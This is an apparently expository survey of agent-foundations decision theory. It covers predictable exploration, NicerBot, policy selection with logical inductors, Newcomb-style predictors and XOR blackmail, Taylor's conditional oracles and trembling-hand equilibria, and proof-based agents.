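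## The case for exploration that others can predict

The agent in Garrabrant's game never learns what would happen if it reliably took the 5, because nobody can foresee its experiments. In *Predictable Exploration*, Abram Demski proposed fixing this by having the agent explore in a way that others can foresee. A predictor would then treat the experiment as it treats a settled choice, and the agent would learn what such a choice leads to.

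Demski saw two problems with the obvious approach, which is to keep epsilon-exploration but trigger it by a rule that is easy to predict.

### Two problems with a public schedule

Suppose an agent usually takes a $5 bill but explores by taking a $10 bill every hundredth day, on a public schedule that its own market can also access. The market gives the $5 a probability near zero on scheduled days and does the same for the $10 on all other days. So every day, the agent has to divide by a probability near zero to evaluate one of the bills. An enforcing trader can also use the schedule to bet against the $10 only on unscheduled days. It gets its stakes back every time and keeps the agent taking the $5 on those days, as if there were no exploration.

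The second problem is that other players may exploit an agent whose actions they can predict. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, an opponent who knows the agent will cooperate can defect and get 3 instead of 2, which leaves the agent with 0. An opponent who knows the agent will defect also defects, and the agent gets 1. An agent that explores predictably therefore learns to defect. This problem doesn't arise with Newcomb's predictor, because it has no payoff of its own.

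Predictable exploration also gives an agent poor evidence in games where it should randomise. In matching pennies, an opponent who can foresee the agent's move beats both heads and tails, so the agent learns that each is worth 0. It never learns that choosing at random would win half the time. In a comment on the post, Demski accepted that predictable exploration over actions can find good fixed choices but gives no information about good mixtures of actions.

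### Exploring over policies

Demski addresses the second problem by having the agent experiment with policies instead of actions. A policy here is a rule that maps what the agent believes to what it does. There are far too many policies for a logical inductor to consider, so Demski looked at a small family of them for games in which both players move at the same time. Each policy in the family sets the agent's probability of cooperating based on its estimate of how likely the other player is to cooperate.

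One member of this family, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate for the other player. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates and p the probability that NicerBot does. With the payoffs above, the other player's expected payoff is

1 + 2p − q

so NicerBot's cooperation is worth 2 to the other player, whose own cooperation costs 1. If NicerBot estimates q correctly and adds ε, then p = q + ε and the payoff becomes 1 + q + 2ε. The other player now gains by cooperating more.

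If two players each simply copied the other's probability of cooperating, any shared value would be stable, including mutual defection. With the small addition, each keeps going slightly above the other until both cooperate with certainty. The addition slightly lowers the payoff against a player who always defects, so a NicerBot with ε = 0.01 gets 0.99 instead of 1. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* concluded that NicerBots are not exploitable in any strong sense, even if they are perfectly predictable.

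Demski's hoped-for sequence is as follows.

1. The agent's exploration rule occasionally selects NicerBot, and the other player can see this.
2. The other player cooperates, since that is the best reply to NicerBot.
3. The agent learns that being NicerBot goes well.
4. It starts to choose NicerBot deliberately on other rounds.

Step 2 fails against many opponents. Demski notes that evidential and causal agents built on logical inductors will defect against NicerBot, which cooperates with the probability it assigns to its opponent cooperating, plus ε. The imitator described earlier is NicerBot without the ε, and an agent with ordinary exploration learned to defect against it. Demski offered a possible reply, that the agent should expect to cooperate only with players who understand game theory better than NicerBot does.

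But a shrewder player also has reason to defect. It can hold out for a more generous policy that Demski calls NicerBot++, which cooperates with a much higher probability than its opponent does. Suppose the agent adds 0.4 to its opponent's probability of cooperating, instead of 0.01. The shrewder player can then cooperate 60% of the time, receive certain cooperation in return, and get 2.4 to the agent's 1.2. If it defects whenever the agent tries anything less generous, the agent learns that 1.2 is the best it can get, since mutual defection yields only 1. The shrewder player gives up some payoff in the early rounds to train the agent.

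*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) connects this to a difficulty that Yoav Shoham and colleagues had identified in research on learning agents. A player in a repeated game benefits both from learning and from shaping what the other player learns, and it is hard to say what pursuing both aims at once would mean. The same difficulty arises in a one-off game if the players learn about it by studying smaller versions of it. In 2017, Demski was willing to set the shrewd player aside and settle for incremental progress.

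Two NicerBots are also not quite in equilibrium. NicerBot's probability of cooperating can't exceed 1, so once q reaches 1 − ε, the other player gains nothing by cooperating more. The best reply to a NicerBot with ε = 0.01 is to cooperate 99% of the time and earn 2.01. Demski acknowledged this but thought play might plausibly fluctuate near NicerBot anyway.

A close relative of NicerBot closes the gap. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, studies games in which each player submits a program and the programs can read each other's source code. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Its probability of cooperating is

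p = ε + (1 − ε)q

This equals 1 only when q = 1. The other player's payoff is then 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which increases with q as long as ε is below one half, so it is highest at q = 1. Two such programs therefore cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

The ε also prevents two programs that simulate each other from running forever, because each layer of simulation stops with probability ε, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. With ε = 0.01, the chain runs for about 100 layers on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the program also cooperates with a FairBot of a quite different design, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will.

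These results support the idea of responding to a forecast instead of committing to an action, but they bypass the learning problem because the players' programs are fixed and open to inspection. Copying also has a drawback, since the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, even though defecting would give it a payoff of 3. Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this in a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

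### Letting an early market state explore

Exploring over policies does not help with the first problem, in which the agent foresees its own experiments. Demski proposed a repair, which he called somewhat unprincipled, based on the fact that a logical inductor can predict less when it has run for less time. The agent decides using an early market state and applies ordinary epsilon-exploration at that stage. The early market cannot predict whether exploration will occur, so every option keeps a positive probability and the ratio formula works. Anyone who computes for longer can rerun the early market and see what it selected.

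On its own, this amounts to running the market for less time, which makes the agent more predictable by making it less intelligent. Demski therefore combined the two repairs. The early market selects only a policy, which specifies how the agent will respond to its later beliefs. Those beliefs come from the market after it has run for much longer.

This can help in a game only if the other player runs for longer than the early stage. Two agents that select their policies at the same stage can't foresee each other's selections. Demski expected play to change dramatically when agents select at different stages, and said that little was known about how such agents would play each other. He also considered adding more stages, at which an agent decides how to decide how to decide. This might help with shrewd opponents, but it gives more power to market states whose beliefs are still close to nonsense.

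### Policy selection, step by step

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) turns the two-stage idea into an algorithm. The agent chooses an action on day n as follows.

1. It runs the logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. If f is the logarithm to base 2, for example, the agent of day 1,048,576 starts from the market state of day 20. Call this early day m.
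2. It uses that market state to estimate the expected utility conditional on selecting each policy in a list, and picks the policy with the highest estimate.
3. If the exploration rule fires, it replaces that policy with a random one from the list.
4. It runs the inductor on to day n.
5. It feeds the day-n market state to the selected policy, which returns an action.

The estimate in step 2 for a policy p is

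E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p)

The unknown x stands in for the actual day n, because n may be so long a number that the early market has not yet priced any sentence containing it. The agent therefore asks how well a policy does on some day that has this early state as its starting point. Not knowing the exact day should do little harm, because the policy can use sentences about day n later. To make sure the early beliefs are good enough, Demski also assumes an inductor that resists a stronger class of traders, whose computing time may grow exponentially.

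Exploration in step 3 comes from self-prediction, as in the four-line agent, except that the agent now acts against the early market's forecasts. The traders of day m can't foresee this exploration. An enforcing trader that pushes down the estimated value of a good policy at that stage loses money whenever exploration selects the policy, so the agent eventually takes the ten-dollar bill in the usual example.

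The list of policies has to grow over time so that the best one eventually appears on it, but it must not grow too fast. With many new policies and little evidence about each, the policy with the highest estimate would tend to be one the market had overrated. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can identify the policies with estimates near the top and profit by betting that they will do worse than estimated, which corrects the prices. Demski did not work out how slow the growth must be but thought it quite likely that some speed works.

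Most of the useful policies are short programs that leave the difficult computation to the later market. One is "take the action with the highest expected value according to the day-n market." Another is NicerBot, which only looks up one probability and adds a small amount to it. An agent can therefore select its policy early and still use the later market's information when it acts.

### The agent that can simulate its predictor

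Policy selection has an advantage in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher pointed out that this extra power can hurt the agent. The agent can work out what the predictor forecast, so it treats the forecast as a fixed fact and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it knows that the agent reasons this way, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

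Nisan Stiennon's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, a post from February 2018, states the problem for a logical inductor. The predictor is the market state of day n − 1, one day behind the agent. The payoff is

U_n = 1,000,000 × P_(n−1)(one-box) + 1,000 if the agent two-boxes

where P_(n−1)(one-box) is the probability that the predictor gives to one-boxing.

With ordinary exploration at a rate of 0.01, an agent that starts out one-boxing learns to two-box, just as the agent in Garrabrant's game learned to take the 10. When it explores by two-boxing, it gets $991,000, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing, so it switches to two-boxing. Once the predictor adapts, the agent gets only $11,000. If it two-boxed reliably, it would get just $1,000, but it can't learn this from choices that the predictor doesn't foresee.

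Suppose the agent uses policy selection and the predictor runs for g(n) steps, where g(n) is less than n but much larger than f(n). The predictor can then repeat the computation that selected the policy, including any exploration. If the early market selects "always one-box", the predictor fills the opaque box and the agent gets $1,000,000. If exploration selects "always two-box", the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The early market learns from these cases that one-boxing is the better policy, and the agent follows that policy even though it could later calculate the exact contents of the box.

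The forecast is not yet available to the early market, so the market can treat it as varying with the policy. If f(n) were larger than g(n), the forecast would already be available to the market that selects the policy, and the agent would two-box again.

Demski also considers a predictor that fills the box whenever it expects one-boxing with at least 95% probability. Policy selection then does slightly better than pure one-boxing by choosing a policy that one-boxes just over 95% of the time. With Stiennon's amounts, the agent always gets the million and also collects the extra $1,000 on almost 5% of days, for an average of just under $1,000,050 a day.

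The predictor in these examples has to forecast an agent that thinks for longer than the predictor does. Demski argues that this is realistic for logical inductors. As long as a powerful agent settles into a reliable pattern, a much younger inductor can learn that pattern from similar agents in similar situations. The forecast can still be wrong, because the older agent always adds some information of its own.

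A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains that agents that search for proofs have no equivalent of policy selection. Suppose the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The predictor uses the same axioms plus the assumption that they are consistent, and puts the million in the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. An agent that stops thinking early can reason that if it one-boxes now, there will be a short proof of this that the predictor can find, so it one-boxes and gets the million.

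But an agent that would like to keep thinking in other problems must recognise that it should stop in this one. It has to do so early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. According to the comment, it is very unlikely that any moment satisfies both conditions. A logical inductor is more likely to succeed, because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger set of axioms without proving them sound.

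### Blackmail and the troll

The same approach works in the XOR blackmail problem. A blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and the blackmailer demands $1,000.

An agent pays if it waits for the letter and then compares conditional expectations, because, given the letter, paying implies that there was no disaster and refusing implies that there was one. An agent that selects a policy beforehand sees that the chance of disaster is 1% either way. If its policy is to pay, it gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. If its policy is to refuse, the letter comes only after a disaster and the agent never loses money to the blackmailer, so policy selection converges to refusing.

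Demski is fairly sure that letting the early market select a policy fails against the troll who blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of exploration. The argument concerns the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". If the early market had a proof of this sentence, it would select a policy of staying put. Any crossing would then have to come from exploration, so the troll would blow up the bridge and the sentence would be true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable. An agent that began with sensible beliefs and crossed safely would stop crossing once it found the proof. A slower-growing f would only delay the discovery.

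Demski had not checked the proof in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth strongly favoured crossing. Demski replied that such a trader would lose all its wealth in a market where prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, but he agreed that the matter needed a closer look.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" that solves more problems at once than any other he knew. It depends on a good choice of f, but he gives no rule for choosing it. Policy selection also suggests a different way to think about actions an agent doesn't take. Someone outside a decision problem can insert one agent after another and see what each would get, but the agent inside sees only its actual situation. By going back to a state of less knowledge, the agent recovers something like the outsider's view. Each early state gives a slightly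 different view, and none is uniquely correct.

### Combining early ignorance with later knowledge

Stiennon tried to use an early stage without giving it control over the policy. In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, the agent decides at an early stage k whether to explore. If it does not explore, it compares its actions on day n. For an action that the day-n market gives a negligible probability, it uses the early market's expectation conditional on exploring and taking that action. In the predictor problem, that expectation is $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

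The substitute estimate leaves out everything the agent has learned since stage k. To show why this matters, Stiennon adds a sentence X. The predictor assigns X a probability of one half, but the agent knows whether X is true by the time it acts. Two-boxing now earns an extra $1,000,000 if X is true. The agent should two-box exactly when X is true. If it does, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of one half and puts $500,000 in the opaque box.

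When X is false, one-boxing brings $500,000. The early market, which doesn't know X, values two-boxing at

1,000 + 1/2 × 1,000,000 = 501,000

and so the agent two-boxes for a bonus it knows it will not get.

Stiennon's solution splits the early estimate into one for each possible value of X and weights them by the later market's probabilities for X. The later market must not provide any information about whether the agent explores. When X is false, two-boxing is now worth $1,000 and the agent one-boxes. When X is true, two-boxing brings $1,501,000 and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so the agent two-boxes. It averages $1,000,500, slightly more than it would get by one-boxing every time.

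This works if X carries no information about the action when the agent explores. Most of the information in a later market does not meet this condition. Stiennon therefore looked for a scrambled version of that information, a variable Y that keeps as much of it as possible but reveals nothing about the action. This resembles a problem in differential privacy, the study of how to release information from a dataset without exposing the individuals in it. The post gives a procedure for building Y and a theorem that, for a suitable inductor, the resulting agent does at least as well in the long run as any agent that always takes the same action.

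The theorem already depended on favourable conditions. Someone has to choose the best stage k and supply Y, and the proof relies on an inductor with a wealthy trader that keeps betting on the best action. Stiennon then found an error and added a notice that the article had major flaws. The procedure maximises what Y reveals about X to someone who also knows the action, but the theorem and examples need Y to reveal as much as possible about X without knowledge of the action. Stiennon also wrote that the result depended heavily on the choice of X, and that including plenty of information in X was not enough.

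A coin toss illustrates the difference. Suppose the action is a guess of heads or tails, and Y records whether the guess matches the coin. Y scores perfectly by the faulty measure because it gives no information about the guess on its own, but determines how the coin landed when combined with the guess. However, Y alone also gives no information about the coin. An agent that held Y fixed while imagining a different guess would conclude that the coin would have landed the other way.

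Stiennon uses this coin in *Counterfactuals thick and thin* to distinguish thin counterfactuals from thick ones. A thin counterfactual is any consistent choice of what to hold fixed when the action changes, such as how the coin landed or whether the guess matched it. A thick counterfactual comes with a reason to prefer one of those choices. For a real coin, that reason comes from knowledge of cause and effect. Stiennon wrote that nobody had yet formalised anything similar for uncertainty about logical facts.

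### Matching ordinary days with exploration days

Later in 2018, Stiennon built a simpler test environment that isolates the difficulty. The agent reports an expected utility for each action, and the environment usually carries out the action with the highest one, but occasionally carries out an exploratory action instead. Before reporting, the agent receives an observation from which it can infer whether exploration will occur. This observation stands in for the later market, which has access to the early market's decision. The agent also has accurate prior beliefs about the whole situation, including its own behaviour.

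An agent that ignores the observation can use its prior beliefs, which give every action a positive probability. It does reasonably well but misses whatever else the observation reveals. An agent that fully uses the observation knows whether it will explore, so the 0/0 problem returns. Stiennon scores agents on the utility they get and on the accuracy of their estimate for the action that occurs.

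Stiennon then described an agent that does as well as possible here. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each observation is a symbol that encodes both whether and how the agent will explore and a hidden state of the world. The agent can tell which symbols mean exploration, but it doesn't know the rest of the encoding.

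Suppose the agent sees a symbol on an ordinary day and wants to evaluate an action it would not normally take. Its evidence comes from exploration days with the same hidden state, when it would have seen a different symbol, so it has to decide which ordinary symbols match which exploration symbols. Each possible matching is a thin counterfactual. The agent uses its prior beliefs to calculate the expected utility of using each matching, then adopts the best one. The true code is among the candidates and leads to the best choices, so the agent gets the highest utility that the forced exploration allows.

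Its estimates are accurate too, at least for the actions it takes. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the exploration rate is ε, then on days without exploration the error is below 4√ε with probability at least 1 − √ε. At an exploration rate of one in ten thousand, the error is below 0.04 with probability at least 99%.

The proof covers only problems in which utility depends on just the action and the hidden state. This excludes the troll and any predictor that fills boxes according to the agent's policy. Stiennon noted that the agent would refuse to cross the troll's bridge in an extended version of the environment. It also refuses bets that it should have agreed to before learning the result. Stiennon wanted to extend the approach to the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents and to real logical inductors. With logical inductors, traders might need a licence to bet on untaken actions,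 and the licence would forbid them to look up the price of the agent's own choice.

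## The case for exploration as a limit that is never acted on

An agent that explores predictably still takes the worse option now and then. Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) proposes a version of evidential decision theory (EDT) that avoids this. The agent works out what would be true if every action had a small positive probability, then lets that probability shrink to zero. It acts only on the result, so it never has to take an action it considers worse.

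### An unstable belief

Taylor started from the agent that is certain it will take the $5 bill, and noticed that this state is extremely unstable. Suppose the agent knows how the world works and gives a probability of ε to taking the $10 bill. Its conditional expectation, in dollars, is then

E(money | it takes the 10) = (10 × ε) / ε = 10

The formula gives 10 whether ε is one half or one in a trillion. It gives 0/0 only at ε = 0, which allows the agent to believe that taking the 10 yields nothing. Calculus similarly defines the slope of a curve at a point as the limit of a ratio that would be 0/0 at the point itself.

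This suggests accepting a belief about an action of probability zero only if it is the limit of beliefs in which that action has positive probability. The belief that taking the 10 brings nothing does not meet this condition.

Building a decision theory on this test is harder because the agent must have beliefs about itself. If it tried to simulate every possible world, each simulation would contain a copy of the agent running the same simulations, so the process would never end.

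### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) had already avoided such loops with the reflective oracle, which Stiennon's construction later used. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly one that consults the same oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

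The oracle's freedom to randomise prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will return 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and both answers are acceptable.

Fallenstein and colleagues used these oracles to build agents that follow causal decision theory. The oracles are not enough for an evidential agent, because they could return anything when asked about a condition of probability zero. Taylor pointed out that the agent would always take the 10 with one consistent oracle and always take the 5 with another. The oracle can't flag conditions of probability zero, because a program could take an action exactly when the oracle reports that the action has probability zero, and then no report would be correct.

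Taylor's conditional oracle compares two conditional probabilities instead. A question names four programs, m1, n1, m2 and n2, each of which returns 0 or 1, and asks which of these is larger:

P(m1 = 1 | n1 = 1) or P(m2 = 1 | n2 = 1)

An agent with two actions needs only one such question: is it more likely to win given the first action or given the second? Utility is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a chance of winning can represent any value in between.

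### The limit condition

Taylor considers a finite set of programs that always halt and make queries only about programs in the set. The programs can therefore make only finitely many queries, and a conditional oracle is a complete list of answers to them. Randomness comes from drawing one list from a probability distribution, and all the programs use that list.

- A distribution is **fully mixed** if it gives every possible list a positive probability, including lists full of wrong answers.
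- A distribution Q **weakly leads to** a distribution R if R correctly answers the questions about how the programs behave under Q. To avoid dividing by zero, the definition compares P(m1 = 1 and n1 = 1) × P(n2 = 1) with P(m2 = 1 and n2 = 1) × P(n1 = 1). If either condition has probability zero, both products are 0 and R may answer anything.
- Q **leads to** R if the pair is a limit of pairs in which the first distribution is fully mixed and weakly leads to the second. Q also leads to any mixture of such Rs.
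- Q is **reflective** if it leads to itself, which means that it correctly answers questions about itself.

The third definition, the limit condition, requires the answer about an action of probability zero to be a limit of answers that were correct when the action had a positive probability, so the answer can no longer be arbitrary.

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective distribution always exists. The theorem applies to a closed, bounded region that is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose a rule assigns each point in the region a non-empty convex set of points in the region. A point and any member of its set form a matched pair. If every limit of matched pairs is also a matched pair, then at least one point belongs to its own set.

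Here the points are distributions, and the rule matches Q with every distribution Q leads to. Taking limits and including mixtures gives the rule two of the properties it needs. To show that Q always leads to something, Taylor mixes Q with a small amount of a fully mixed distribution, picks a distribution that the mixture weakly leads to, and shrinks the added amount to zero. Because the region is closed and bounded, a subsequence of the picked distributions converges, and Q leads to its limit.

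### Why the agent takes the 10

In Taylor's model of the two bills, the world is a program that returns 1 if the agent takes the 10 and 0 if it takes the 5. The agent asks the oracle which action makes winning more likely and follows the answer.

1. Take any fully mixed distribution. Some of its lists send the agent to the 10 and others to the 5, so both actions have positive probability.
2. Both conditional probabilities are therefore defined. The chance of winning is 1 given the 10 and 0 given the 5.
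3. Any distribution that this one weakly leads to must answer "the 10" with probability 1.
4. Limits and mixtures of such distributions also answer "the 10" with probability 1.
5. A reflective distribution leads to itself, so it is one of these limits or mixtures. The agent takes the 10 every time.

The agent takes the 5 only under the fully mixed distributions of the first two steps, and it never acts on those distributions. They are not reflective, because under them the agent sometimes takes the 5 even though the correct answer is always the 10. Taylor acknowledged in the comments that this causes other problems.

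### Selten's trembling hand

Taylor compares the result to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a concept from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. But this puts no limit on what a player plans to do in situations that never arise.

Suppose player 1 can end a game with 1 point for each player, or pass the move to player 2, who then gives both players either 2 points or none. In one Nash equilibrium, player 2 plans to give none, so player 1 ends the game. Player 2's plan is foolish but doesn't lower player 2's score, because player 2 never gets to move.

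Reinhard Selten redefined perfect equilibrium in 1975 to deal with parts of a game that play does not reach. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) describes his method. Each player has a small probability of making a mistake at every decision, and every available move has a positive chance of being the mistake. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these perturbed games as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Selten called this "complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality". His paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, proves that every finite game in which players remember their earlier moves and information has at least one perfect equilibrium.

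In the example, player 1 now sometimes passes the move by mistake. Player 2 then does better by planning to give each player 2 points, so player 1 passes deliberately. The foolish plan disappears for the same reason that the false belief about the 10 does.

Van Damme presents perturbed games as a way to evaluate counterfactuals. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed judging a claim about what would happen if some condition held by looking at the most similar world in which it does hold. Van Damme treats the slightly perturbed game as that world, but adds that different perturbations can give different results.

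Selten puts the mistakes in the players' moves and treats mistakes at different decisions as independent. Taylor puts them in the oracle's answers, where a fully mixed distribution may correlate them because one list supplies all the answers. Van Damme notes that correlated mistakes typically rule out fewer equilibria than independent ones.

### Mistakes that work as threats

After publishing the post, Taylor found an error caused by correlation. To handle more than two actions, Taylor had split the agent into a chain of two-action agents. The first either takes the first action or passes control to the second, which chooses among the rest. Taylor originally thought the limit condition would prevent the agents in the chain from keeping each other from doing better.

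In the counterexample, the first part chooses between a utility of 0 and passing control to the second part, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The best result is 1, but there is an equilibrium in which the first part always passes control and the second always chooses 1/2.

Suppose that in one of the nearby fully mixed distributions, the second part chooses 1 by mistake on about 1% of occasions. On 99% of those occasions, the first part also makes a mistake and takes the 0. The expected utility given that the second part chooses 1 is then

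0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

compared with about 0.5 for choosing 1/2, so the second part chooses 1/2. As the mistakes become rarer, the correlation can remain or grow stronger. In the limit, the first part never takes the 0, yet the fear of it still determines the choice. Taylor called these "irrational threats".

A direct construction that lets the oracle name one of several actions could fix the problem for a single choice among three options. Taylor still considered it serious for sequential decisions and for games in which all the players want the same outcome.

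Independent mistakes would prevent this failure, because the first part would be just as likely to pass control whatever the second part did. But they don't prevent every bad result. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) discusses a game in which a player can keep the next move or hand it to someone else. In one of Selten's equilibria, she hands it over because she trusts the other player's future choice more than her own, even though keeping the move and choosing well would never give her a lower payoff. Independence would also stop an agent from treating its own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice, which many defenders of evidential decision theory want to allow.

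### Equilibria among several agents

*MIRIx Stanford report* describes a 2015 workshop, attended by Taylor and five others, that made an early attempt to apply evidential reasoning to games. The report showed how a limit can support cooperation. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate together with probability 1 − δ and defect together with probability δ. With the payoffs used earlier, a player can expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, however small δ is. A commenter found that the workshop's definition of equilibrium was too permissive, because an outcome qualified as long as, for every other action a player could take, some response by the opponent would leave that player no better off.

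Taylor's conditional oracles impose a stricter condition. If every combination of moves has positive probability, each player must expect the same utility from each of its own moves. Otherwise the oracle would always recommend the better move, and the other would have probability zero.

Mutual cooperation is compatible with this condition. Suppose both players cooperate 96.96% of the time, both defect 1.04% of the time, and each of the two mixed outcomes occurs 1% of the time. Cooperating and defecting then each have an expected payoff of about 1.98, because a player who defects faces a defector about half the time. Similar distributions exist in which defection is increasingly rare, and their limit is mutual cooperation. Swapping the first two percentages gives both moves an expected payoff of about 1.02, and the corresponding limit is mutual defection. The theory allows both outcomes and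 gives no reason to expect mutual cooperation, the better one.

It can also rule out good arrangements. In one version of Chicken, a driver gets 4 for swerving, 5 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 in a crash. If both drivers independently go straight 10% of the time, each averages 4.05. But going straight then averages 4.5, compared with 4 for swerving, so each driver would do it more often. In every equilibrium where all four outcomes have positive probability, both drivers average only 4.

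The nearest concept in philosophy is Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium. *Dependency Equilibria* explains that players' choices in such an equilibrium do not cause each other but may be correlated, and that each player maximises conditional expected utility. Meulemans and colleagues drew on Spohn's idea for their self-predicting agents, and they offer a reason to expect correlation. Their agents have a prior that favours simple universes, and a universe takes less code to describe if its agents are similar, so each agent expects similar agents to behave alike. Taylor's theory, by contrast, allows any correlation that meets the limit condition.

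### From oracles to logical inductors

No ordinary program can answer every question that a reflective oracle answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can approximate one. The program's guesses eventually come as close as desired to the oracle's behaviour, but nobody can tell at any given time how close they are, so an agent with a deadline could not rely on them.

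That result is about ordinary reflective oracles. Taylor's existence proof covers only finite sets of programs, and Taylor left open whether the theory extends to infinite sets. The proof also gives no practical method for finding a reflective distribution. One commenter praised the result but was sceptical of any decision theory that depends on a black box.

Even with an oracle, positive probabilities are easier to get than correct conditional expectations. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes an ideal predictor whose conditional probabilities are always defined because it includes pure chance among its hypotheses. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues do the same. But these probabilities can still be wrong about actions an agent never takes. Taylor's agent avoids this error because it has the program that describes its world, and conditioning on the 10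 shows what that program returns.

A logical inductor has no such guarantee. An enforcing trader can keep the expectation conditional on taking the 10 near zero while the probability of taking it is still positive. If that probability shrinks, the limit of the expectation is also near zero. The trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the 10, and in Taylor's theory the agent's mistakes are purely hypothetical. Taking the limit removes both the harm from exploration and the evidence it would have produced. Taylor listed a version of the theory for logical inductors as an open question.

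### What the limit does about predictors

Making exploration infinitely rare does not remove the objection that exploration misleads an agent about predictors, because the objection doesn't depend on how often the agent explores. The outcome depends on whether the predictor would foresee the agent's mistakes.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program with the same list of oracle answers. It then predicts the action correctly every time, even when a wrong oracle answer causes the action. Under every fully mixed distribution, one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing earns $1,000. The same comparison holds in the limit, so the agent one-boxes and never has to try two-boxing.

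Garrabrant's game pays the agent a bonus for being expected to take the $5 bill. The forecast is the same whichever bill the agent takes, so taking the $10 bill looks $5 better however rare the agent's mistakes are, including in the limit. The agent therefore always takes the $10 bill and earns $10 a day, slightly less than it would earn with exploration and far less than the $105 it would earn by reliably taking the $5 bill.

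Taylor also left open whether a form of the Troll Bridge problem could defeat the theory. A troll that punishes mistakes would never see this agent make one, but it could still affect the nearby distributions that the agent's beliefs come from.

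## Proposals that do without random exploration

Taylor's agent never acts on its mistakes, but the theory still has to assume them to specify what the agent believes. Other researchers have looked for a theory that needs no random mistakes, real or imaginary.

### Is exploration a hack?

A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, the post that introduced Stiennon's test environment, called exploration "a hack" and argued that an agent already has a natural source of uncertainty. While it is still thinking, it could come across a good argument for any of its options, so it can't yet rule any of them out. The commenter thought the right decision theory should make do with this uncertainty, and wanted to see someone formalise it.

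Another reader asked why, in that case, nearly all algorithms for multi-armed bandits rely on exploration. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several levers with unknown average payouts. If a good lever happens to pay badly at first, a player who never returns to it will go on underestimating it. The reply was that a bandit problem has many rounds, so information from early rounds is useful later. The hack is exploring in a one-off decision just to make the counterfactuals well defined.

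This distinction is less sharp for a logical inductor, which can learn about a one-off decision from simpler versions of itself that explored. Their exploration produces real evidence, much as pulling a lever does, although the agents that bear the losses from it are not the ones that benefit.

The post's author agreed that exploration is a hack, but thought the source of an agent's uncertainty was a separate question from how the agent should form counterfactuals. The enforcing trader shows why the questions are separate, because it can maintain a false belief about the $10 bill even while the market is unsure what the agent will do, as long as the agent never takes that bill. Uncertainty from unfinished reasoning prevents division by zero, but it does not supply evidence about the action the agent avoids.

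### Agents that prove what their actions bring

An agent with strong enough proof methods can solve the two-bill problem without exploring. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the pseudonymous cousin_it (2017) describes an agent that can find out whether any given sentence has a proof in Peano arithmetic. It chooses as follows.

1. It lists every sentence of the form "if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows". With finitely many actions and outcomes, the list is finite.
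2. It finds all the sentences on the list that have proofs.
3. It takes the action that appears with the best outcome, and settles ties by a fixed order.

With the two bills, the agent can prove that taking the 10 brings $10. A second proof that taking the 10 brings nothing would do no harm, because the agent judges each action by the best outcome it has proved for it. A proof that taking the 5 brings $10 could mislead the agent, but if it took the 5 for that reason, it would receive $5, and arithmetic would contain a proof of a false statement. If the axioms are sound, this cannot happen, and the agent gets $10.

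Benya Fallenstein pointed out in a comment that the agent may still prove the false sentence about the 5. If ties go to the 10, the agent provably takes the 10, so every statement of the form "if the agent takes the 5, then..." is trivially true. Such a proof is harmless because the agent takes the 10 anyway.

This agent has no explicit "chicken rule" (a rule that makes it take any action it proves it will not take), but Demski noted that its design implicitly contains one. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome, and would then have reason to take it. *Musings on Exploration* counts this as an implicit exploration step.

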